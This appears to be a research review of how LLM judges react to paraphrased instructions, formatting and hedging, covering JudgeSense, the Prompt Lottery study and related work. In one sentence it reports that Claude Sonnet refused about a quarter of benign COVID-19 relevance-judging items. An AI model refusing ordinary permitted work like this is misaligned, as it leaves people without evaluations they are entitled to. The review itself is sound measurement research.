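Of the 29 metrics, 23 were sensitive and six were robust. None was both, which was possible if the shift was real but tiny, or neither, which was possible if the data were inconclusive. Rewriting raised the comprehensiveness score by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 5 in the grading system RottenReviews. It lowered the score for analytical depth by 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 in ScholarPeer, another grading system, which compares each review with a human-written one.

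With Gemini as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics kept the same classification. The other five included three of the six that had been robust, so only three were robust with both judges. These three metrics all concern the number of insights in a review or how far an author could act on them. This fits the researchers' suggestion that judges are more consistent when they look for specific content than when they form an overall impression.

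The test can label a metric "robust" even when its scores for individual reviews change a lot, because the permitted average shift grows with the spread of the differences. The total number of insights passed because its average fell by only 0.36, but the standard deviation was 4.6, which means that many individual reviews gained or lost several insights. A metric for relevance failed with an average shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale. In an earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover*, the same metric had the same average shift but a wider spread, and it passed. Given enough reviews, a judge that scored at random would also pass, because its changes would average out to zero.

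Three graduate students checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, with two students on each pair. In 94% of their answers, they said both versions would give the paper's author essentially equivalent feedback. The remaining 6% cannot explain the largest shifts. If 6% of the rewrites accounted for the whole rise in comprehensiveness, their scores would have had to rise by an average of 6.4 points on a five-point scale. But two of the students gave an average of only 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness, so slight changes in many reviews could explain some of the smaller shifts.

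Rewriting also raised the scores for objectivity and fairness, which can depend on wording as well as content. If a rewrite removes a sarcastic remark but keeps the criticism, a human might also call the new version fairer.

The study does not test whether the metrics respond to a change of substance, because all the rewrites are supposed to preserve the substance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that preserve it and edits that change it. Seven judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the surface, such as the word order, while others changed the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. The researchers collected graded scores and set the cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after surface edits. With that cut-off, the judges on average kept their verdict after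 94.5% of surface edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits to the claim.

### Markdown and plain prose

Rewriting a whole review changes many things at once. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) isolated the effect of markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each of 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders, to cancel out position bias, and could declare a tie.

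Style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the two versions of 30 answers, without knowing which side the markdown would be on:

| Judge | Style bias, 50 pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
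| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

This is the cleanest of these experiments on formatting, but its human baseline is weak. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what would be expected by chance. They also chose the version they would rather read and use, instead of judging whether the content was the same.

The bias score measures how often a judge chooses markdown, not how strongly the judge prefers it. A judge that rated every pair equal and broke ties in favour of markdown would score +1.00, even if it would never choose a wrong answer in markdown over a right one in prose. This tie-breaking could still decide a close contest between two models. Testing whether markdown can outweigh a mistake would require pairs in which the better-formatted answer is wrong.

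Some of the preference may also be justified, because headings and lists help a reader follow a calculation. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to this. The preference was generally strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where Claude showed no bias and GPT-4o preferred prose.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs of answers in which one answer used more list formatting. They compared the votes with the choices of reward models, which score responses during the training of other language models. The reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and more than half of those that tested vagueness.

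Real users show a similar pattern. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French site for comparing chatbots, found that a one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold was associated with 19% higher odds of winning for the answer with more bold. The figure adjusts for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting, but it is still a correlation, and the answers with more bold may have been better in other ways.

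The effect of formatting probably also depends on what the judge is deciding. In Chen and colleagues' study, changing the format reversed only 2.9% of verdicts on whether a claim went too far. Those were single claims rather than whole answers, so the comparison with Soumik's result is rough. Still, a tidy layout is less relevant to a narrow question than to choosing the better answer overall.

### Confident and cautious wording

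The largest of these experiments on tone used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, half of them accepted. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper twice, once in confident language and once in cautious language. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance. The table gives percentages of the 504 papers:

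| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident version, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. The researchers also had each model review ten papers ten times to see how much its ratings varied by chance. Gemini's ratings varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so many of its changed decisions are probably noise. Claude's standard deviation was only 0.49 points. In a separate comparison of wording typical of native and non-native English writers, Claude's decisions changed about equally in both directions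 (7.5% and 8.5%). The split for confidence was far more lopsided, at 21.0% to 2.8%.

The share of changed decisions depends heavily on how close the ratings are to the cutoff. Claude's average rating fell from 4.6 for confident papers to 4.2 for cautious ones, crossing the cutoff of 4.5. Qwen's fell from 8.0 to 7.7, and almost no decisions changed.

The cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging much more than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (expressions such as "may" and "appears to") per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that heavy hedging lowers scores than that confident wording raises them.

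### When a rewrite is equivalent

That penalty is a bias only if hedging is a matter of style rather than content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat it as style, and used automatic measures to check the content of their rewrites. Average similarity to the original was at least 0.998 out of 1 for both the cautious and confident versions, but a measure of overall similarity may barely change when "improves" becomes "may improve". On a separate measure of factual consistency, the cautious papers scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedges and other markers of confidence raised the cautious papers' score to 0.935.

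Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as a change of substance, and their annotators mostly agreed. In 48 of 58 pairs, at least two of the three annotators said that the version without the hedge claimed more than the evidence supported. A reviewer that scores a cautious paper differently may therefore be responding to what the paper claims. But the cautious paper does not obviously deserve the lower score, since a modest claim is easier to support.

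Lengthening a claim can also change its meaning. Chen and colleagues tried to pad claims without doing so, but the generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Annotators judged that two-thirds of the edits in the first batch of 46 changed the claim. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description of something changes the claim. The researchers dropped both tests that lengthened claims. RAND's longer-version test could have the same problem.

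Chen and colleagues define an equivalent edit as one that leaves the correct verdict unchanged under the judge's criterion. Making the tone more formal is therefore an equivalent edit if the judge is checking facts, but not if it is grading tone. By this definition, the relabelled stories in *Know Thy Judge* are the most convincing equivalent edits here, and the cautious papers are the least convincing.

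*RATE* (2024) rewrites each text twice, once to add a feature and once to remove it, so that incidental changes such as corrected grammar occur in both versions and cancel out. Its estimated effects on reward models differed from those obtained with a single rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method for their lists. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared two rewrites, but Amirshahi and colleagues compared rewrites with human originals, so the shifts they found may partly reflect general polish.

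A better human check is affordable. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students, paid $15 an hour, compared answers before and after editing. Each of four kinds of edit added a cue, such as an appeal to authority, without changing the answer itself. The students rated 250 pairs for each kind, comparing the two versions on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality. A formal test showed that the average ratings were within 0.30 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale.

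## JudgeSense and the rewording of the judge's instructions

Two developers who want a judge to check facts will probably word the request differently, but both would expect the same verdicts. JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, tests this expectation with instruction paraphrase, rewording the judge's instructions while keeping the judged text fixed.

### The items and the wordings

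The benchmark has 880 items, drawn from four datasets with human labels:

| Task | Items | Source | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: is the statement correct? | 250 | TruthfulQA | YES or NO |
| Coherence: how well does the text hang together? | 250 | SummEval | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance: which passage fits the query better? | 250 | TREC-COVID | A or B |
| Preference: which response is better? | 130 | MT-Bench | A or B |

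Each task has five wordings of the instructions, and each item uses two of them. For factuality, one wording is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another is "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)." The judge answers each wording twice, which provides the repeat baseline.

Eight companies trained the 25 judges. Seven are Alibaba models, all from its Qwen series, and the rest came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Zhipu. The researchers left out OpenAI models because they could not access them with known settings within their budget. All but one judge ran at a temperature of zero.

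### The score and the endpoint

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the judge gives the same answer under both wordings. A high score means low sensitivity, despite the name. The study's main result, or endpoint, is ΔJSS, which is JSS minus the repeat baseline averaged over the two wordings. A ΔJSS of −0.05 means rewording lowered agreement by five percentage points.

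A little algebra shows what this difference measures. For a given item, let pₖ be the probability that the judge gives answer k under one wording, and qₖ the probability under the other. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs with the second agree with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each agrees with probability Σpₖqₖ. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives:

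expected ΔJSS = −½ × Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

averaged over the items.

Suppose a judge always gives a summary 4 under one wording and always 5 under the other. The formula gives −½ × (1 + 1) = −1, a complete loss of agreement. Suppose a noisier judge gives 4 on 60% of runs and 5 on 40%, and the new wording reverses these shares. Its most common score also changes from 4 to 5, but its agreement is 0.52 between runs with the same wording and 0.48 between runs with different wordings, so the loss is only 0.04.

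The formula also shows that the expected loss is zero only if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Two different wordings almost never do, so finding that a loss is "significantly different from zero" is not very informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore test whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect they consider practically important.

### Why some results are not read

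DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose low repeat baseline on coherence made its loss look small, compares with Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

| Judge | Same wording | Different wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | 0.054 |

Claude Haiku almost always repeated its score when the wording stayed the same, but it scored 52 of the 250 summaries differently when the wording changed. DeepSeek scored 96 differently, so a developer who switched wordings would see more changed scores from DeepSeek, even though its loss is only about a quarter as large as Claude's.

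The paper has results for 98 combinations of judge and task, which it calls cells. The rule against interpreting cells with a repeat baseline below 0.90 excludes 11 of them and leaves 87. Six of the 11 are on coherence.

Without the rule, DeepSeek's 0.054 would look better than the coherence result of any of the 19 judges that passed. The best of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, lost 0.062 from a baseline of 0.902. That baseline barely clears the limit, so Gemini's apparent stability may also be partly due to noise.

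The averages depend much less on the rule. Even if all six excluded judges had lost nothing on coherence, the average loss would fall only from 0.181 to 0.138, which would still be the largest average loss among the four tasks.

On relevance, the rule excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a baseline of 0.789 and lost a further 0.158 when the wording changed, far more than the average of 0.034. Most of this loss was probably due to formatting. The software could not read 32.7% of Sonnet's answers under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, and it counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. Sonnet also refused to answer about a quarter of the time, apparently because the items were about COVID-19, while Haiku refused none of the same prompts. The software leaves refusals out of the score, so Sonnet's result covers only the items it did not refuse.

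A clear drop in agreement from a low baseline can still be good evidence. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used the same kind of subtraction to study GPT-4.1 as a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics requests. The judge compared the same two models' answers to 500 requests under several sets of instructions. Repeating the default setup unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2% of requests, so baseline agreement was about 0.79, low enough that JudgeSense's rule would have excluded these results.

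Yorke nevertheless found an effect. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than the average rate for unchanged repeats of the two setups (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.1 points). These instructions were not a paraphrase, because they changed what the judge was supposed to prioritize, but the statistical point applies to paraphrases too.

Yorke's results also suggest that many working judges would have a lower baseline than those in JudgeSense. Repeating an unchanged prompt altered 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, but only 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave the verdict alone. JudgeSense asks for the verdict alone and turns off visible reasoning where the provider allows it, so a developer whose judge gives its reasoning first cannot assume that it is as repeatable as the judges tested there.

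### What rewording cost on each task

The table gives the average loss over the judges that passed the baseline rule:

| Task | Judges | Vendors | Average loss | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 8 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

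The standard errors treat the judges from each vendor as a cluster. Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, for example, differ in size but come from the same generation of one company's models. If all three react badly to a wording, the cause may be something in their shared training, and counting them as independent evidence would overstate the strength of the study's evidence about judges in general. Clustering to account for this similarity made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large.

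When every judge was treated as independent, the average losses on all four tasks were clearly above the 0.02 threshold, but with the larger standard errors from clustering, only those on coherence and factuality were. Preference came close, at (0.045 − 0.02) / 0.012 = 2.1 standard errors above the threshold, but with seven vendors and a correction for testing four tasks, it needed to be about 2.4. Rewording may still affect preference and relevance. Their average losses are above 0.02, but the study has too few vendors to be confident that the true values are.

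Standard errors based on only six to eight clusters can still be too small. This is a minor concern for coherence, which is 6.2 standard errors above the threshold, and a more serious one for factuality, which is 3.1 above.

The 0.02 threshold is also open to question. The researchers disclose that they set it after seeing the first judge's results. At 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

Coherence has the largest loss partly because it is scored on a five-point scale. A slight change in the judge's assessment can move a score from 3 to 4 but would leave a YES unchanged. To test this, the researchers grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and scores of 1 to 3 as "low". The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality instead of three times. A different cutoff might have given a different figure, but the five-point scale evidently explains much of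 the gap.

Most of the disagreements on coherence were by a single point. A difference that small would matter little to a developer roughly sorting good summaries from bad ones, but it could decide which summaries pass if the cutoff is 4.

The judges were not very accurate on coherence either. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human score on 45.2% of items, while a judge that always answered 4 would have matched 34.8%. The human score is the average of three people's ratings, rounded to a whole number, so an exact match is hard to achieve. On factuality, relevance and preference, the best judges were right on about 90% of items or more.

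The smaller losses on the two-answer tasks can hide large shifts in the judge's confidence. If rewording lowers the probability of YES from 95% to 60%, the judge's answer at a temperature of zero will usually still be YES, and the benchmark will record perfect stability. The same shift could change the verdict on a harder item.

### From changed verdicts to changed benchmark results

JudgeSense counts every changed verdict equally, but a benchmark's headline figure also depends on the direction of each change. If rewording turns five verdicts from safe to harmful and five others from harmful to safe, the reported harm rate stays the same.

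This cancelling happened in Yorke's experiment. The instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome on more than a quarter of requests, but moved the overall score by only 0.49 points out of 100. A developer ranking two models would hardly notice, but someone training another model on the individual verdicts would have a different set of labels.

The changes in verdicts caused by rewording do not always cancel out in the overall results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's prompt, with three wordings for each of four combinations of structure and framing. The measured rate of harmful responses differed by up to 24.2 percentage points across all 12 versions, and by up to 20.1 points between wordings with the same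 structure and framing.

With 400 responses, random flips in the verdicts would rarely move the rate by more than about seven points, so the largest shift must have been mostly systematic, with one wording making the judge stricter than another. That shift is also a maximum, and the typical effect of rewording in Zhang's experiment could be much smaller, so it is not directly comparable with JudgeSense's averages.

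The ranking of the six models changed less than their scores did. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.89, which corresponds to slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models swapping places. A strict wording tends to raise every model's harm rate, and a shift shared by all the models does not change their order. But a company that has promised to keep its harm rate below a fixed level could pass or fail depending on how the judge's prompt is worded. The effect also depended heavily on the type of request, with the harm rate varying by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment.

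### Model size and age

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether larger models are less sensitive to wording by comparing Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They used a single family to avoid confusing the effect of size with that of a vendor's training methods.

On factuality, the three models lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044, from smallest to largest. On relevance, they lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the largest did slightly worse than the smallest. Size therefore did not predict stability, but the evidence is thin. On coherence, where the losses are largest, only the 32-billion-parameter model passed the baseline rule, and on preference the 8-billion-parameter model failed it. Many of the individual estimates are also too imprecise to detect an effect as large as the one estimated. The small models' one clear disadvantage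 was that they more often gave different judgments on identical input.

Newer models were not consistently better or worse. Among the sixteen judges that passed the baseline rule on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average loss, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked near the bottom. But Llama 4 Scout, which is newer than several of the others, had the largest loss. Vendor, size and training method vary along with age in this group, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the pattern.

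Choosing the judge carefully still matters, because losses on coherence ranged from 0.062 to 0.332. A judge's size or release date gives little indication of where in that range it will fall, so a developer would have to measure each candidate.

### Running a judge inside an agent harness

For most of the study, JudgeSense sent each item directly to the model through its provider's programming interface (API). Many developers instead use an agent harness, software that manages the model's instructions, tools and settings while it works on a task. JudgeSense ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both ways with the same items and wordings, but the harness sent items in batches of fifty and did not let the user set the temperature.

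| Task | Route | Same wording | Different wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Factuality | Agent harness | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | Direct | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Coherence | Agent harness | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.124 |

Claude's answers became less consistent in the agent harness, both on identical input and across wordings. Agreement on identical input fell more, so the difference between the two shrank, and judging by the losses alone, the harness would seem to have made Claude less sensitive to wording. Relevance and preference showed the same pattern. By the 0.90 rule, only the factuality result from the agent harness could be interpreted.

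The researchers checked that the prompts were identical, every batch returned a full set of answers, and the software could read every answer. The remaining explanations include the temperature, the grouping of fifty items in one request, and any extra instructions the agent harness adds. The experiment changed these at the same time, so it cannot show which was responsible.

The effect depended strongly on the task. Later versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus repeated their factuality answers 97% and 99% of the time in the same agent harness, but their coherence scores only 62% and 85% of the time. Random noise alone would probably have affected both tasks. The researchers suggest that the agent harness mainly affects items the judge was already undecided about.

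The test covered only one agent harness and three models from one vendor, so the size of the effect may differ for other harnesses and models. Still, it shows that stability measured through a direct connection can disappear in the setting where a judge is used, so developers should repeat the test in that setting.

### The withdrawn first version

The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense tested 13 judges. It always put the correct answer first in the pairwise tasks, and it used hardcoded items, which the researchers had written directly into the program that built the test.

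Twelve of the 13 judges answered "A" every time in the pairwise tasks. The researchers then reported results for a version that swapped the order in about half of the pairs. Nearly all the judges still seemed to answer "A" every time, which the researchers attributed to position bias.

The rebuilt benchmark, which shows every pair in both orders, does not support that explanation. The median judge now chooses "A" on 52% of the relevance items and 50% of the preference items, and no judge does so on more than 60%. Several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were judges in both versions. A fault in the old items or software is therefore a more likely cause than a universal preference for the first answer.

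The factuality task had another fault. Four of its five wordings asked whether a response was correct, but the other asked, "Does this response contain factual errors?" For an accurate response, the right answer was YES to those four and NO to the other. The software compared the YES and NO answers without allowing for this, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly appeared to contradict itself.

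One wording of the judge's instructions in JudgeSense was reversed by mistake, which made each of the 13 judges change its answer on about 37% of items. This uniformity revealed the mistake, since models of such different quality would be unlikely to share a weakness to the same degree. JudgeSense first excluded the pairs with the reversed wording, then removed that wording from the rebuilt version.

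These faults matter to anyone who has seen the original figures. The first version ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most consistent judge of coherence, with a score of 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the least consistent, with 0.387. In the rebuilt version, the scores across all 25 judges range from 0.56 to 0.89.

For the first draft of the rebuilt version, the researchers tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The three judges had similar results because they were closely related. When the researchers tested 25 judges from eight vendors, the choice of judge mattered about as much as the task, so they withdrew that conclusion too.

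The rebuild introduced new faults, which the researchers found before releasing the final set. In one, the wording alone revealed the right answer because the program rotated through the pairs of wordings in step with the correct and incorrect statements. In another, the same response appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

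The researchers found these problems by asking what a program with no understanding of the text could score. For example, people preferred the longer response in about 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge that only counted words would have looked fairly competent. The final set has equal numbers of longer and shorter winners. Always choosing the longer response now scores 51% on preference, and always answering "A" scores 50%. This check takes little effort, and the first version would have failed it.

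### Whether the wordings ask the same question

The study depends on the wordings being equivalent, because a good judge may have reason to change its answer if one wording asks for something slightly different from another. The rebuilt version has five wordings for each of four tasks, which makes ten pairs of instructions per task and 40 in total. Nobody independently rated these pairs to confirm that they are equivalent.

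An automatic check confirmed that both wordings in each pair called for the same set of answers, pointed in the same direction and named the right quality to judge. It could not confirm that a reader would understand them as the same question, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this equivalence. The rebuilt version is weaker in this one respect than the first version, in which two annotators reviewed every pair.

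The check would have taken little work. Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate whether pairs of judge prompts required the same evaluation, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

The paper prints all 20 wordings, so readers can compare them. The coherence wordings all name coherence and define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, so a difference in meaning seems unlikely to explain a loss of 0.181. The preference wordings leave a little more room for doubt, because one asks which response is "better" and another asks which is "of higher quality". A short, direct answer might be better for a particular user without being of higher quality.

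The wordings in some pairs also differ in how strictly they require a bare answer. One relevance wording says "Answer A or B only", while another says "Answer A or B". A judge that adds a sentence of explanation under the looser wording may be following its instructions, but the software could fail to read the reply. Claude Sonnet's relevance result shows how large this effect can be.

Other experiments have used looser paraphrases. Yagubyan compared two judge prompts on ten questions, with 20 runs of each, and found that the preferred response changed on several questions. Only one prompt told the judge to work step by step, which could change how it reaches a verdict, so the result does not isolate the effect of wording. JudgeSense's short instructions avoid this problem, but they are simpler than the detailed rubrics that many judges use in practice.

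The 20 wordings are limited in what they can represent because they are all in English and all come from the same researchers. The statistics also treat them as fixed, not as a sample of the ways people might phrase a request. Each item appears with only one pair of wordings, so the results cannot show which wording is best or worst.

### Whether prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported for language models comes from how researchers score their answers. On this view, a model often gives an equally good answer to a reworded question, but a rigid scoring program marks it wrong. Most of the apparent sensitivity disappears when an LLM judge does the scoring.

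They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods where these existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

The most striking result came from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The automatic method did not read the model's written answer at all. It calculated which of the listed options the model considered most probable, which can depend heavily on whether the options carry letters or numbers. By this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range with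 the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Rankings also became steadier. For four open-source models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 with the automatic method to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the automatic method could recognise equal expressions written differently, the correlation was already 0.96 and the judge hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the problem was bad scoring, and that a good scoring program could fix it without an LLM judge.

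The argument is compatible with JudgeSense because the two experiments changed different prompts. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models being tested and kept the judge's instructions the same, while JudgeSense rewords the judge's instructions and keeps the judged text the same. A judge could be very good at recognising differently phrased answers and still be affected by the wording of its instructions.

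Hua and colleagues tried a different judge, GPT-4o mini, on ARC-Challenge. Its average accuracy figures for the seven models were within one percentage point of Gemini's. This changed the judge model, not the wording of its instructions. The task was also easy for a judge, which only had to compare an answer with the correct one. None of the four JudgeSense tasks supplies a correct answer. Rewording might well matter less when a correct answer is available, but neither study tests that.

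JudgeSense is also less exposed to the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Its judges reply with a YES or NO, a letter or a digit, so there are no synonyms for the software to miss. Unreadable replies lower agreement on exact repeats as well as across wordings, so subtracting the baseline removes much of their effect. The subtraction fails when one wording produces many more unreadable replies than the other, as happened with Claude Sonnet on relevance, and Hua and colleagues' explanation is probably right there. But their explanation cannot account for Claude Haiku's loss of 0.206 on coherence if Haiku's replies were readable digits that changed between wordings.

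Hua and colleagues' human check shows that some sensitivity remains even with careful scoring. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This share was lowest, at 52%, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These human marks describe the models taking the test, and the experiment has no repeat baseline, so we can't tell how many of the changes would have happened without rewording. But the marks do show why stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable individual answers. In the ARC-Challenge sample, Gemma 2's answers switched between correct and incorrect on 14% of the questions, although its overall accuracy barely changed across prompts.

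## The Prompt Lottery study and the human baseline

JudgeSense assumes that people would read its different wordings as the same question. In an October 2026 study, Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork tested that assumption for their own prompts. They asked people whether reworded instructions called for the same evaluation, then had both people and models follow the instructions. They call the result a "prompt lottery" because a response's grade depends partly on which of several reasonable prompts the developer happened to write.

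The study covers 12 datasets and six kinds of judge task. In some tasks, the judge answers yes or no to a question, such as whether a chatbot's reply is interesting. In others, it scores a response from 1 to 5 for correctness, or from 1 to 10 for overall quality. Not every task suits every dataset, so there are 33 combinations. Five models judged each combination at a temperature close to zero, using five wordings of the prompt, which gives 33 × 5 × 5 = 825 conditions.

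### Checking that the prompts match

Each set of five contains an original prompt and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus. For example, one original is "Is the response understandable?" and one of its paraphrases is "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Both require a Yes or No answer.

The researchers checked the prompts in three ways. Three language models rated the similarity of each pair, and their averages ranged from 79% to 84%. Embeddings, which turn texts into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared only about 38% of their vocabulary. The three human annotators rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 and largely agreed with each other.

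### Three baselines for agreement

The main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters and correcting for chance. Here the "raters" are five wordings given to the same model. A score of 1 means the wording never changed the grade.

Subasic and colleagues compare the judges' scores with three baselines:

- **Identical reruns, 0.89.** Each model judged 100 items five times with a fixed prompt.
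- **People, 0.80.** Ten freelancers followed the reworded instructions on 650 items, with at least three people per item.
- **Convention, 0.61.** This is the usual rule-of-thumb minimum.

The first baseline shows how much disagreement comes from noise, which Bellibatlu and colleagues handle by subtracting repeat agreement item by item. The second shows how much disagreement to expect from careful human readers.

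### Results by task and model

The table gives Fleiss' kappa across the five wordings:

| Task | GPT-4o | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-oss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting (yes/no) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Quality (yes/no) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Specific (yes/no) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Understandable (yes/no) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
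| Correctness (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Groundedness (1–5) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality (1–10) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Content match (1–5) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Only four of the 40 task-model combinations exceeded 0.61, three of them on groundedness, or whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. No model was stable on every task. GPT-oss had one of the highest scores in the table on correctness (0.85) and the lowest on whether a reply is interesting (0.15).

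The overall average of 0.40 is about the same as the 0.39 the researchers found when they kept the prompt fixed and raised the temperature to 0.7. Rewording the prompt therefore affected these judges about as much as adding considerable randomness.

Like the basic form of Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa ignores the distance between scores. This probably contributes to the low result for overall quality, which has ten possible scores. A developer who only needs a rough grade may find the scores more consistent than a kappa of 0.28 implies.

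### Why the paper also gives 0.24

The paper's headline result is a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, not to 0.40. The 0.24 figure is close to the midpoint of two other averages in the text, 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for scored tasks. But in the table, those two groups average 0.34 and 0.46.

The table leaves out the summarisation tasks, but they can't explain the gap. If each dataset counts equally, they would need an average kappa of about −0.43 to lower the average for the scored tasks to 0.28, and Fleiss' kappa for five raters cannot fall below −0.25. Leaving them out also doesn't affect the yes/no tasks.

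The paper does not explain the difference. One of its captions refers to consistency "both across models and prompts", so the lower figures may include disagreement between the five models. The 0.40 is the better estimate of the effect of rewording because it comes from comparing each model only with itself.

### Why yes/no tasks look stable

All five wordings produced the same answer on 32% of items in the yes/no tasks and 14% in the scored tasks. After correction for chance, however, agreement was higher in the scored tasks (0.28) than in the yes/no tasks (0.21).

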